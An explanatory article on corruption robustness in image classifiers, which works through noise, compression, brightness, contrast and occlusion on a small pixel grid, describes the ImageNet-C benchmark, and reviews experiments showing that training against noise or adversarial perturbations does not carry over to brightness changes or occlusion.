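# Occlusion and Brightness Changes as Failure Modes Separate from Noise in Image Classifiers

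## What do noise, compression, brightness changes and occlusion do to an image?

An image classifier is a program that labels what a picture shows, such as "Persian cat" or "toy poodle". Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled photographs of fairly high quality. Cameras in streets, factories and cars produce worse images, with grain from a cheap sensor, blocky artefacts from heavy compression, glare, dim light at dusk, or a lamp post in front of a pedestrian. Researchers call such a change a corruption when the correct label stays the same, as it does when a cat is partly hidden by a fence.

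A classifier is robust to a corruption if it still labels images correctly when the corruption is present. A network can stay accurate on noisy or heavily compressed images but lose accuracy when something covers part of the object or the light changes, so calling a model simply "robust", as people often do, leaves out which corruptions it is robust to. These corruptions are different mathematical operations on the image.

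### The operations on a small grid

A computer stores an image as an array of numbers. A greyscale image has one number per pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, therefore has 150,528 numbers. A classifier is a function that maps these numbers to a label. *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (Dodge and Karam, 2016) describes how the last layer of the network computes a probability for each class, and the most probable class is the prediction.

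Take a greyscale image of sixteen pixels, with a dark background on the left, a bright object on the right and a little texture in both:

```
 40   60  200  220
 60   80  220  240
 40   60  200  220
 60   80  220  240
```

**Noise.** Gaussian noise adds a random number n to each pixel value x, giving x′ = x + n. Each n is drawn independently from N(0, σ²), the normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. This imitates the grain of a poor sensor or a dim scene. Software then clips any result outside the range 0 to 255, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 255 to 255.

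**Compression.** A JPEG encoder cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed patterns, which range from a flat patch to a fine chequerboard. It divides each weight by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. The decoder multiplies the whole numbers by the step sizes and adds up the weighted patterns. A lower quality setting uses larger steps, so small weights round to zero and their patterns are lost from the block.

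The sixteen-pixel image is too small for a real JPEG block, but 2 by 2 blocks show the same mechanism. Each block is a weighted sum of four patterns: flat, left against right, top against bottom, and diagonal. Each weight is half of a signed sum of the four pixel values, so the block 40, 60, 60, 80 has weights of 120, −20, −20 and 0. Compression divides each weight by a step of 50 and rounds the result, so 120 ÷ 50 = 2.4 becomes 2 and the others become 0. The decoder multiplies the 2 by 50 to get a flat weight of 100, which sets every pixel to 50. In the bright blocks, the flat weight of 440 becomes 450, or 225 per pixel.

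```
noise, σ = 20             compression, step 50
 52   35  207  204         50   50  225  225
 57  111  198  249         50   50  225  225
 22   65  214  183         50   50  225  225
 84   69  218  255         50   50  225  225
```

Compression has removed the texture but left the edge between background and object as clear as before. Noise has changed every pixel value (the last would be 259 but is capped at the maximum), yet the average has changed only from 60 to about 62 in the dark half and from 220 to 216 in the bright half.

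**Brightness.** A brightness shift adds the same number b everywhere and then clips: x′ = clip(x + b). A negative b darkens.

```
brightness, b = +60       brightness, b = −60
100  120  255  255          0    0  140  160
120  140  255  255          0   20  160  180
100  120  255  255          0    0  140  160
120  140  255  255          0   20  160  180
```

In the dark half of the brightened image, neighbouring pixels differ by as much as they did before, and subtracting 60 restores the original. In the bright half, the values should have become 260, 280 and 300, but clipping set them all to 255, so subtracting 60 gives a uniform 195. Any texture whose values were all 195 or above would have produced the same white patch, so no classifier can tell from the patch which texture was there. The harm done by a given b therefore depends on the image. Brightening by 60 is fully reversible if no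 value is above 195, but it removes the detail from an overexposed image. Darkening clips low values to 0, which is what happened here to 40 and 60.

**Contrast.** A contrast change multiplies each value's distance from the mean μ by k, giving x′ = μ + k(x − μ). The grid's mean is 140, so k = 0.4 raises 40 to 100 and lowers 240 to 180. When k is below 1, every value moves towards the mean, so nothing clips and the loss comes from rounding. At k = 0.05, the range shrinks from 40–240 to 135–145, and grey levels less than 20 apart can merge when the file stores whole numbers.

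**Occlusion**, which some papers call obstruction, replaces part of the image x with a covering material c, giving x′ = m·x + (1 − m)·c. The mask m is an array the same size as the image, with 1 where the original shows and 0 where it is covered. In experiments c is often plain grey or black, while in a photograph it is another object with its own texture and outline. The example covers the four central pixels with a grey of 128.

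```
contrast, k = 0.4         occlusion, grey square
100  108  164  172         40   60  200  220
108  116  172  180         60  128  128  240
100  108  164  172         40  128  128  220
108  116  172  180         60   80  220  240
```

Occlusion leaves twelve of the sixteen values unchanged. The other four no longer contain any information about the original values, so no filter or rescaling can recover them, and a classifier has to rely on the remaining twelve.

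The average change per pixel is a poor guide to these effects. It is about 16 grey levels for the noise, 14 for the compression and 18 for the occlusion, so the three look alike by this measure. It is about 48 for the brightening and the contrast reduction, although the object still stands out plainly from the background in both images.

### Scoring a classifier

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly. The tester then applies a corruption to the same images and measures accuracy again. The accuracy drop is the difference between the two in percentage points. The robustness score is their ratio, A_corrupted ÷ A_clean, so a score of 1 means no loss of accuracy. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) use this score for every corruption they test in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*

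Both numbers can mislead unless clean accuracy is reported with them. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when a square covers part of each image, and another's falls from 50% to 40%. The second model has the smaller drop (10 points against 20) and the higher score (0.80 against 0.75), but it classifies fewer of the covered images correctly. A later paper by the same group, *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2020), gives an extreme example. An untrained model guessing at random is just as accurate on corrupted images as on clean ones, so its robustness score is 1. The group therefore compares scores only between models of similar clean accuracy.

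A score also depends on the severity of the corruption, which has no common unit. In 2019, Laugros and colleagues started each severity range where a standard network's accuracy began to fall and ended it where the damage became visually disturbing to people. For occlusion, this gave square masks of 5 to 15 percent of the image size. A year later, the same group set the ends of the range at a 5 percent and a 30 percent loss of accuracy for ResNet-50, a widely used network. The masks then had sides of 60 to 127 pixels on a 224-pixel image, or roughly 7 to 32 percent of its area, so "robust to occlusion" would mean rather different things in the two studies.

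### ImageNet-C

Early studies chose their own corruptions. Dodge and Karam ran four networks on 10,000 pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, and tested blur, noise, reduced contrast and two forms of compression. Accuracy under JPEG compression held up until the quality setting went below 10 on a scale where 100 is best. Under noise with a standard deviation of 90 grey levels, accuracy averaged less than 20%, although people could still recognise the pictures easily. The study did not test brightness shifts or occlusion.

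The test that became standard is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, introduced partly to stop researchers from picking whichever corruptions flattered their method. It applies 15 corruptions, at five severities each, to ImageNet's validation images. The final version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), sorts them into four groups:

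- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Nearly half of the fifteen corruptions on the list are noise or blur. Brightness is one, and occlusion is missing, an omission that Laugros and colleagues criticised in 2019. The usual summary figure, mean corruption error (mCE), divides a classifier's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an older network, and averages the fifteen results. The entries also overlap slightly because the dataset's files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a "noise" image contains some compression.

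Snow, frost and fog do hide things, but the frost corruption, at least, does not seem to be a good stand-in for occlusion. YAMLE, a Python library, includes an adaptation of the benchmark's original code in which frost adds a weighted photograph of ice to a weighted copy of the whole image. Even at the highest severity, the original image keeps a weight of 0.6, whereas an opaque cover would reduce that weight to zero. Spatter is a closer match. It is one of four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supply for validation and keep out of the main fifteen, and they describe it as rain or mud that can occlude a lens. At its two highest severity levels, the code paints mud-coloured patches over the image using what is in effect the masking formula above.

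The same code defines the five severity levels for full-size images. Noise and brightness values are fractions of the full pixel range, so 0.1 is about 26 grey levels.

| Corruption | Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | σ | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Brightness | amount added | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Contrast | factor k | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
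| JPEG | quality | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |

Every amount in the brightness row is positive. ImageNet-C brightens images and never darkens them with this corruption, although Hendrycks and Dietterich describe it as varying with daylight intensity, which a reader could easily take to include dusk. A good brightness score on ImageNet-C is no evidence about underexposed pictures. (YAMLE's header lists its departures from the original code, and the brightness function is not among them.)

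The operation also differs a little from plain x + b. The code converts each pixel to hue, saturation and value, where value is the largest of the red, green and blue numbers. It adds the chosen amount to the value, clips the result, and converts back. A grey pixel gains the same amount in all three channels, as in the formula. A coloured pixel keeps its hue and saturation, so its channels grow in proportion. At level 2, an orange of 200, 100 and 50 becomes about 251, 126 and 63. At level 5, any pixel whose largest channel is above the midpoint of the scale is clipped to the maximum value. A darker orange of 160, 80 and 40 then comes out identical to the lighter one, so the image keeps their colour but loses the shading between them.

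The same severity level can do different amounts of damage depending on the type of corruption. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal image representations, uses ImageNet-C. In its tests with the model CLIP, Gaussian noise noticeably lowered accuracy from level 3, and shot noise only from level 4. It left out level 5 because the pictures were altered too drastically. ImageNet-C's five preset levels also miss parts of the range of visible change. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) scored images by how much they had visibly changed and found most of ImageNet-C's brightness images between 0.4 and 0.8. Sampling the brightness setting evenly put most images between 0.6 and 0.9. For defocus blur, ImageNet-C had no images below 0.2 or above 0.8.

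### Training against a corruption

The simplest defence is to train the network on damaged images. In Gaussian augmentation, the training program takes an image x with its label y, draws a fresh array of noise n, and adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss L(x + n, y; θ), which grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. Over many passes, the network receives many noisy copies of each photograph, usually with clean images mixed in, and the adjustments push it towards giving every copy the same label. The developer chooses σ, which sets the strength of the noise. A fair test uses corruptions that differ from those in training, so Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

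Adversarial training replaces the random noise with the most harmful small change the program can find. For each image, the program searches for a perturbation δ, with no entry larger than ε in size, that makes the loss as high as possible, and then trains the network to label x + δ correctly. The fast gradient sign method finds an approximate δ in one step: x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL), where ∇ₓL measures how the loss changes with each pixel. With ε = 6, every pixel moves by 6 in whichever direction raises the loss, so the top left pixel of the example grid goes from 40 to either 34 or 46. Projected gradient descent repeats this in several smaller steps. The perturbation depends on the network as well as the image, so the program has to recompute it as the network trains. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe corruption robustness as average accuracy over changes that don't depend on the classifier,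 and adversarial robustness as accuracy under the worst small change tailored to it.

Either method exposes the network to one kind of change, but developers would like it to help with other kinds too. When training against one corruption improves robustness to another, the gain is called transfer, and corruptions that tend to protect against one another in this way form a corruption family. Hendrycks and Dietterich expected better results on ImageNet-C to indicate general gains in robustness because its corruptions are many and varied. Testing this takes experiments, since the formulas alone don't show whether robustness to one operation transfers to the others. A network that had learned deeply enough what a cat looks like might cope with x + n, x + b and a masked image alike, but there would be no particular reason to expect a network that had only learned to ignore grain to cope with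 a white patch or a missing head.

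## Does a model trained to resist noise also resist brightness changes and occlusion?

Training on noisy images makes a network much better at classifying noisy images, and often compressed ones too, but experiments have found no dependable gain against brightness shifts and none against occlusion. Fog or reduced contrast can reduce a noise-trained network's accuracy far more than an ordinary network's.

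"No transfer" means that a corruption does as much harm after noise training as before, and "made worse" means that it does more. Accuracy on the corrupted images alone can't distinguish the two, because noise training usually lowers clean accuracy a little and lowers the other scores too. A fair comparison uses each network's drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted images.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments published between 2018 and 2020. Two studies from 2026 repeat parts of them on other networks.

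### From one noise to another

The earliest and most pessimistic result comes from Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018). In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, they trained copies of ResNet-50 from scratch, each on one kind of distortion, to sort pictures into sixteen everyday categories such as dog, car and chair. The networks consistently beat human observers on the distortion they had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did little better than guessing on uniform noise, which adds a random amount from a fixed range to every pixel. Training on uniform noise helped just as little against salt-and-pepper noise.

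A year later, Laugros and colleagues found almost complete transfer between noises. They trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on five broad ImageNet classes (bird, dog, insect, primate and fish) with ten thousand images each. The ordinary version had a clean accuracy of 83%. Three others each trained on one noise as well as on clean images. Their robustness scores were:

| Noise in training | Gaussian | Salt-and-pepper | Speckle |
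|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Gaussian | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Speckle | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Differences in noise strength probably explain much of the disagreement. Geirhos and colleagues first turned each picture grey and cut its contrast to 30%, which left pixel values between 0.35 and 0.65 on a 0 to 1 scale. Their main test of uniform noise then shifted each pixel by up to 0.35 in either direction, more than the picture's entire remaining range. That noise has a standard deviation of about 0.20, which would rise to about 0.67 if the picture were stretched back to full contrast, compared with 0.38 at the highest level of ImageNet-C. An ordinary network did little better than guessing on these images, whereas the noise in the later study reduced its accuracy by only about a fifth.

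Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, also point to the "vastly higher noise severities" in the 2018 experiment. Higher severity can't be the whole explanation, because Geirhos and colleagues drew their training noise from eight strengths, and by the same conversion five of them are about 0.38 or less. That is below the 0.5 that Rusak and colleagues used for their best noise-trained network.

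The reduced contrast may also have mattered because it left every intact pixel in the salt-and-pepper images between 0.35 and 0.65, while every damaged pixel was exactly 0 or 1. A network could therefore do well by learning to ignore the extreme values, which would not help against uniform noise because it alters nearly every pixel. The training data differed too, since the single-distortion networks of 2018 were trained without ordinary colour photographs. These explanations are compatible, and the two experiments differ in too many ways to choose between them. The experiments do support treating noises of moderate strength as a corruption family, though this can fail when the noise is extreme.

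Even at strengths covered in training, the protection can be narrow. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained Inception v3, another ImageNet network, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation up to 0.4. Under ImageNet-C's strongest Gaussian noise, the network classified 57% of images correctly when the program added the noise in memory, but only 10% when it used the published JPEG files. Compression changed the network's label for one noisy picture from "space shuttle", given with 99% confidence, to "submarine", although people can hardly see the difference.

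Averaged over the five severities of Gaussian noise, the network's advantage over an ordinary one shrank from 27 percentage points on images kept in memory to under 4 on the JPEG-compressed files. A likely reason is that JPEG compression makes the noise in neighbouring pixels correlated, whereas all the noise in training was independent from pixel to pixel. Compression alone does not explain the drop, because the network did better than an ordinary one on images with JPEG damage and no added noise (63.6% against 56.2%).

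With some training recipes, a noise-trained network can also cope with noise that has gone through JPEG compression, but a good score on uncompressed noise doesn't guarantee it. Rusak and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further, adding noise of standard deviation 0.5 to half the images in each batch. On the compressed test images, its accuracy rose from 39.2% to 49.4% over all fifteen corruptions, and from 42.3% to 47.1% over the twelve that are not noise. Those averages imply that accuracy on the three noise corruptions rose from about 27% to 59%.

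### From noise to the other corruptions

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) gives the most useful figures for individual corruptions. It uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart to ImageNet-C. The researchers trained a network with Gaussian noise, choosing a strength between 0 and 0.1 at random for each training step. This network classified 92% of images correctly under shot noise, the grain that appears when a sensor captures little light, compared with 68% for an ordinary network. Its accuracy under JPEG compression was 91%, compared with 80%. It did worse than the ordinary network under changes in brightness (92% compared with 95%), fog (72% compared with 90%) and contrast (57% compared with 82%).

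Clean accuracy also fell, from 96.3% to 93.7%. In the same experiment on ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and noise strengths up to 0.4, clean accuracy fell from 76.2% to 74.3%. The table shows how many percentage points each corruption takes off the network's own clean accuracy, averaged over five severities.

| Corruption | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, noise-trained | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, noise-trained |
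|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 28.5 | 1.4 | 33.3 | 6.1 |
| JPEG | 16.2 | 2.9 | 9.9 | 4.3 |
| Pixelation | 23.1 | 3.9 | 18.0 | 12.5 |
| Glass blur | 39.5 | 13.2 | 34.4 | 22.1 |
| Brightness | 1.3 | 1.3 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| Fog | 6.3 | 21.8 | 19.1 | 26.9 |
| Contrast | 14.0 | 36.7 | 31.7 | 38.5 |

Noise training also helped with several corruptions that are not noise. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy drop from JPEG compression is less than a fifth as large for the noise-trained network as for the ordinary one. The noise-trained network scores lower under brightness changes on CIFAR-10 only because its clean accuracy is lower. With fog and contrast changes, however, noise training made the accuracy drop itself larger. Yin and colleagues relate this pattern to how quickly each corruption varies across the image.

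Results for blur are less consistent than the glass blur row suggests. Motion blur lowered accuracy by about the same amount in both CIFAR-10 networks, 15.5 points for the ordinary one and 16.5 for the noise-trained one. Laugros and colleagues found that training against one of four kinds of blur protected strongly against the others but did not help with Gaussian noise.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) extends this to vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. Despite the word "adversarial" in the title, the models were fine-tuned on images with ordinary Gaussian noise or Gaussian blur. Each fine-tuned model improved on new images with the corruption it was trained on but gained almost nothing on images with the other. Accuracy on clean images also hardly changed, so it can't be hiding a gain on the other corruption.

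### Contrast and fog

The averages over five severities conceal how badly a noise-trained network can do on low-contrast images. Ford and colleagues give the CIFAR-10-C results level by level:

| Contrast level | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Noise up to 0.1 | Noise up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 94.7% | 86.7% | 90.5% | 76.5% |
| 3 | 93.7% | 82.1% | 63.7% | 36.5% |
| 5 (strongest) | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% | 18.0% |

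At the strongest level, the networks trained on Gaussian noise were not far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, while an ordinary network classified six in seven of the same images correctly. Accuracy was lower when the training noise was stronger. Averaged over the levels, it was 92.2% without noise, 58.9% with noise up to 0.1 and 41.5% with noise up to 0.4. Lower accuracy on clean images explains some of the last network's low average, but not its drop from 76.5% to 36.5% between the first level and the third. The results for fog were similar. At the strongest level of fog, accuracy was 76.6% for the ordinary network and 38.0% for the network trained with milder noise.

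On ImageNet, the harm from noise training depends on whether the altered images are saved as JPEGs before testing. When Ford and colleagues applied the contrast change in memory, noise training lowered average accuracy from 45.2% to 39.0%, and from 30.7% to 17.3% at the fourth severity level. On the published JPEG files, the averages were 35.9% and 35.8%. Noise training also lowered accuracy on fog by six points when the fog was applied in memory, but both networks scored about 52% on the compressed files.

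Two effects seem to have cancelled out. Compression lowered the ordinary network's accuracy on low-contrast images by about nine points and the noise-trained network's by only three, which was enough to make up for the latter's weakness on contrast. Cameras commonly save photographs as JPEG, so the compressed test may be closer to what a classifier receives in use. Noise training still did some harm on the compressed files, where the noise-trained network scored 13.1% at the fourth contrast level and the ordinary one 16.2%.

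It is fair to say that Gaussian augmentation reduces robustness to contrast changes and fog on uncompressed images, most of all at high severity, but this is not a general rule about noise training. Rusak and colleagues obtained their gain of nearly five points on the non-noise corruptions with compressed files, which fits Ford and colleagues' finding that the penalty largely disappears on compressed images.

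### Adversarial training

Adversarial training might seem an entirely different defence from training on random noise. Ford and colleagues explain why it should help against noise as well. Imagine a linear classifier, for which the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. If it misclassifies a fraction μ of the copies of an image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, then the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

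d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Take σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a typical noisy copy lies 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5, from the original. An error on one noisy copy in a hundred therefore implies another error more than twenty times closer to the image. Anything that pushes the boundary away from the image reduces both kinds of error.

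Neural networks are not linear, but Ford and colleagues found that this relationship held approximately for most test images. They also found an exception, an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits that did worse in noise than an ordinary one. The formula relates small perturbations to random noise, so it gives no reason to expect better performance when part of an image is covered or its brightness changes.

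Laugros and colleagues tested that directly. They trained ResNet-18 networks with perturbations from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and from projected gradient descent (PGD), of up to about 13 grey levels per pixel, and computed robustness scores for ten corruptions. Five of them matter here:

| Training | Noise | Blur | Brightness | Contrast | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
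| FGSM | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| PGD | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

Two other variants of the attacks gave similar scores. Laugros and colleagues conclude that adversarial robustness and robustness to common corruptions are independent. This fits the average score over all ten corruptions, which was 0.85 both before and after PGD training, better than it fits the scores for individual corruptions. The noise and blur scores improved considerably, while the contrast score got worse. Because the score divides by clean accuracy, a general decline in accuracy cannot explain the drop for contrast.

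The CIFAR-10 evidence on whether adversarial training hurts robustness to contrast changes is uncertain because the result depends on which ordinary network is used for comparison. The adversarially trained network averages 77.0% on contrast, about 10 points below its clean accuracy of 87.3%. The ordinary network in Ford and colleagues' paper averages 92.2%, only about 3 points below its clean accuracy. The ordinary network in Yin and colleagues' paper has the same design and nearly the same average over all corruptions, but it scores 82.3% on contrast, 14 points below its clean accuracy. Adversarial training therefore made the drop from clean accuracy larger than in the first network but slightly smaller than in the second. In both papers, adversarial training made performance on fog worse. Gaussian augmentation lowered contrast accuracy so much that it did harm by either comparison.

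Rusak and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 32.0% accuracy on ImageNet images with non-noise corruptions, compared with 42.3% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The largest losses were on fog and contrast. Much of the gap arises because the adversarially trained network was also less accurate on clean images, at 60.5% compared with about 76%. As a fraction of clean accuracy, accuracy on the corrupted images fell only from 0.56 to 0.53.

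### Brightness

In these results, Gaussian augmentation did not improve resistance to brightening and did no clear harm. A gain would be hard to detect on CIFAR-10-C, where brightening lowers an ordinary network's accuracy by only 1.3 points. The drop is larger on ImageNet, but the two available comparisons disagree. Yin and colleagues found that ResNet-50's accuracy drop grew from 6.5 to 7.4 points with Gaussian augmentation. Ford and colleagues tested Inception v3 on brightened images and measured 68.6% accuracy for the ordinary network and 68.8% for the noise-trained one. Their clean accuracies were 75.9% and 74.2%, so the drop shrank from 7.3 to 5.4 points. These differences of one or two points look like variation between networks. The benchmark contains no darkened images, so the results cover only brightening.

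Adversarial training may make networks more vulnerable to brightness changes. In the experiment by Laugros and colleagues, it lowered the brightness score from 0.94 to 0.87, and all four adversarially trained networks scored between 0.86 and 0.88. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network shows no such harm, losing only 0.2 points to brightening. One possible reason for the difference is severity. The brightness changes that Laugros and colleagues used reduced an ordinary network's accuracy by 6%, compared with 1.4% on CIFAR-10-C. A weakness that appears only under strong brightness changes would not show up in the milder test. But the image collections and networks also differ, and the evidence of harm here comes from a single study.

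### Occlusion

Far fewer experiments test occlusion, because ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C leave it out. Laugros and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks scored 0.93 to 0.95 on occlusion, about the same as the ordinary network's 0.95. This is weak evidence against transfer, because the test was very easy. If the mask sizes of 5 to 15 percent refer to the side of the square, the largest covered little more than 2 percent of the picture. The ordinary network lost only a twentieth of its accuracy, which left almost no room for any training method to improve it. Laugros and colleagues had dropped JPEG compression from their benchmark as harmless because its score was above 0.97, and occlusion at these sizes was not much more harmful.

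Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) used much larger masks in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*. Their experiment used a small network and Fashion-MNIST, which contains grey 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing. They added noise to the activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next, rather than to the pixels, and then retrained the later layers on clean images.

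The researchers compared two kinds of noise in the model's activations. Unstructured noise is independent and equally strong in every activation, much as Gaussian augmentation is in every pixel. To make structured noise, they measured how a particular corruption shifts the activations and generated random noise with the same pattern of variation. For occlusion, they used a black square with sides 60 percent of the image height, which covered 36 percent of the image.

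| Corruption | No noise | Unstructured noise | Structured noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 59% | 62% | 82% |
| Occlusion | 46% | 44% | 78% |
| Brightness | 57% | 44% | 84% |
| Contrast | 23% | 16% | 49% |

Here an ordinary network lost a lot of accuracy, and unstructured noise restored none of it, since the difference between 46% and 44% is within measurement uncertainty. On brightness changes, the network with unstructured noise did clearly worse than the one without. Lower clean accuracy probably doesn't explain this, because both networks scored 79% on elastically distorted images, which suggests similar general ability.

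The noise in each row came from the same corruption as the test, so the large gains in the last column do not show transfer. When Preble and colleagues took the noise pattern from a different corruption, most of the benefit disappeared. The benefit for occlusion was among the most dependent on a matching pattern. A pattern derived from snow helped substantially with brightness, but most others did not. The gains do rule out the explanation that the network was too small to cope with a large black square, since it could cope when its training included the right kind of variation.

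The experiment by Preble and colleagues is a limited guide to larger classifiers. It used noise in the activations, which is not the same as noise in the pixels. They tested ordinary Gaussian augmentation only against adversarial attacks, although they expected it to do little for other corruptions. Together, their experiment and the results of Laugros and colleagues best support the view that resistance to noise does not transfer to occlusion, and neither study gives good reason to think that it makes a classifier more vulnerable to occlusion. A firmer answer would require testing an ImageNet-scale network trained with noise, using masks large enough to greatly reduce an ordinary network's accuracy.

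## Why does robustness to noise not carry over?

Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently, so most of its effect cancels when a network adds up many pixels. A brightness shift raises or lowers all the pixels together, so its effects can accumulate. An opaque cover removes part of the evidence. Training against noise makes a network less sensitive to small independent errors, but does little to determine how it responds to a brighter image or a hidden object. This argument is exact for a simple linear model. Experiments on real networks support much of it, though fog and contrast are harder to explain than noise.

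### A linear scorer

A linear scorer multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds the results to get a score, w·x, and assigns the label if the score exceeds a threshold. Independent noise with standard deviation σ changes the score by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Adding b to every pixel changes the score by b times the sum of the weights.

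Two scorers for the sixteen-pixel grid of dark background and bright object can be equally sensitive to noise but respond differently to brightening. The edge scorer gives each dark pixel a weight of −1 and each bright pixel a weight of +1, while the total scorer gives every pixel a weight of +1. Both have ‖w‖ = 4, so noise with σ = 20 typically moves either score by about 80. Brightening every pixel by 20 does not change the edge score, because its weights sum to zero, but it raises the total score by 320, about four times the typical change from noise.

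With d pixel values, the sum of the weights can lie anywhere between −√d‖w‖ and √d‖w‖. A brightness shift with b = σ has the same overall size as typical noise (σ√d), but it can move the score by anywhere from zero to √d noise standard deviations. That maximum is 4 for sixteen pixels and about 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image, which has d = 150,528.

Only a scorer with equal weights everywhere reaches the upper limit, and such a scorer measures only average brightness. If the weights had random signs, their sum would typically have a magnitude of about ‖w‖, and the brightness shift would change the score roughly as much as the noise does.

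Training against noise does not control where in this range a scorer falls. Suppose that training minimises the squared error (w·x − y)². Averaged over the noise n, the error becomes

E[(w·(x + n) − y)²] = (w·x − y)² + σ²‖w‖²

The cross term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. Noise training is therefore ordinary training plus a penalty on the squared weights, called a ridge or Tikhonov penalty. Training with random brightness shifts of standard deviation τ would instead add τ²(Σw)², where Σw is the sum of the weights. With σ and τ both at 20, the brightness penalty is zero for the edge scorer and 102,400 for the total scorer, but the noise penalty is 6,400 for both. The noise penalty therefore does not favor the edge scorer, even though that scorer withstands brightness shifts.

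Brightness shifts don't affect the edge scorer unless they clip pixel values. Brightening by 60 turns the bright half white and lowers the score from 1,280 to 1,080. Reducing contrast with k = 0.4 instead lowers the score from 1,280 to 512, so the label changes if the threshold is 600.

### From the scorer to a network

Close to any one image, a neural network behaves roughly like a linear scorer whose weights are the network's gradient, the rate at which its output changes with each pixel. *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) credits Bishop with proving in 1995 that, for weak noise, training on noisy inputs is essentially equivalent to smoothing the network's output. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) gives a version of the derivation in which the noise penalizes the gradient at each training point the network already fits. The penalty depends on the gradient's length, so it leaves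 the sum of the gradient's entries as free as the sum of the weights is in the linear case.

These derivations rest on approximations that hold for weak noise, but the noise in the experiments was often strong. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (Dhifallah and Lu, 2021) derives a weighted ridge penalty for a simplified network with random features, in the limit of very many noisy copies of each image. The proof depends on a conjecture, which the paper's simulations support.

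To change a label, a random perturbation has to be much longer than the most harmful one, as the distances in Ford and colleagues' linear example showed. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) found that the ratio of the two lengths is about √d for a linear classifier, where d is the number of input dimensions. They extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries curve only slightly, and their estimates closely matched the deep networks they tested. This protection depends on the direction being random, and uniform brightening always has the same direction, so a network can tolerate a lot of noise and still be sensitive to brightening.

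Convolutional networks allow a more direct test of the weight sum's role. Their first layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter computes a linear score for the patch it covers. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) points out that adding c to every pixel changes a filter's output by c times the sum of its weights, except near the image border. Many networks then set negative outputs to zero, so if the shift makes all of a filter's outputs negative, the next layer receives only zeros from that filter.

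Izmailov and colleagues studied Bayesian networks, which average predictions over many plausible settings of the weights. A prior is an assumption, made before training, about which settings are plausible. They compared two special priors for the first layer of a small convolutional network that classified handwritten digits:

- One prior kept weights small in directions in which the training images hardly vary. It raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3% but did not help much with brightness or fog.
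- The other kept the sum of each filter's weights near zero. It greatly improved accuracy under brightness changes and fog but did not help with Gaussian noise.

This is the best experimental support for the linear argument, because each change to the weights helped only with the corruption that the algebra predicted it would. But the network and images were small, and averaging over weights made the network unusually fragile. Ordinary training shrinks the weights towards zero in directions absent from the data.

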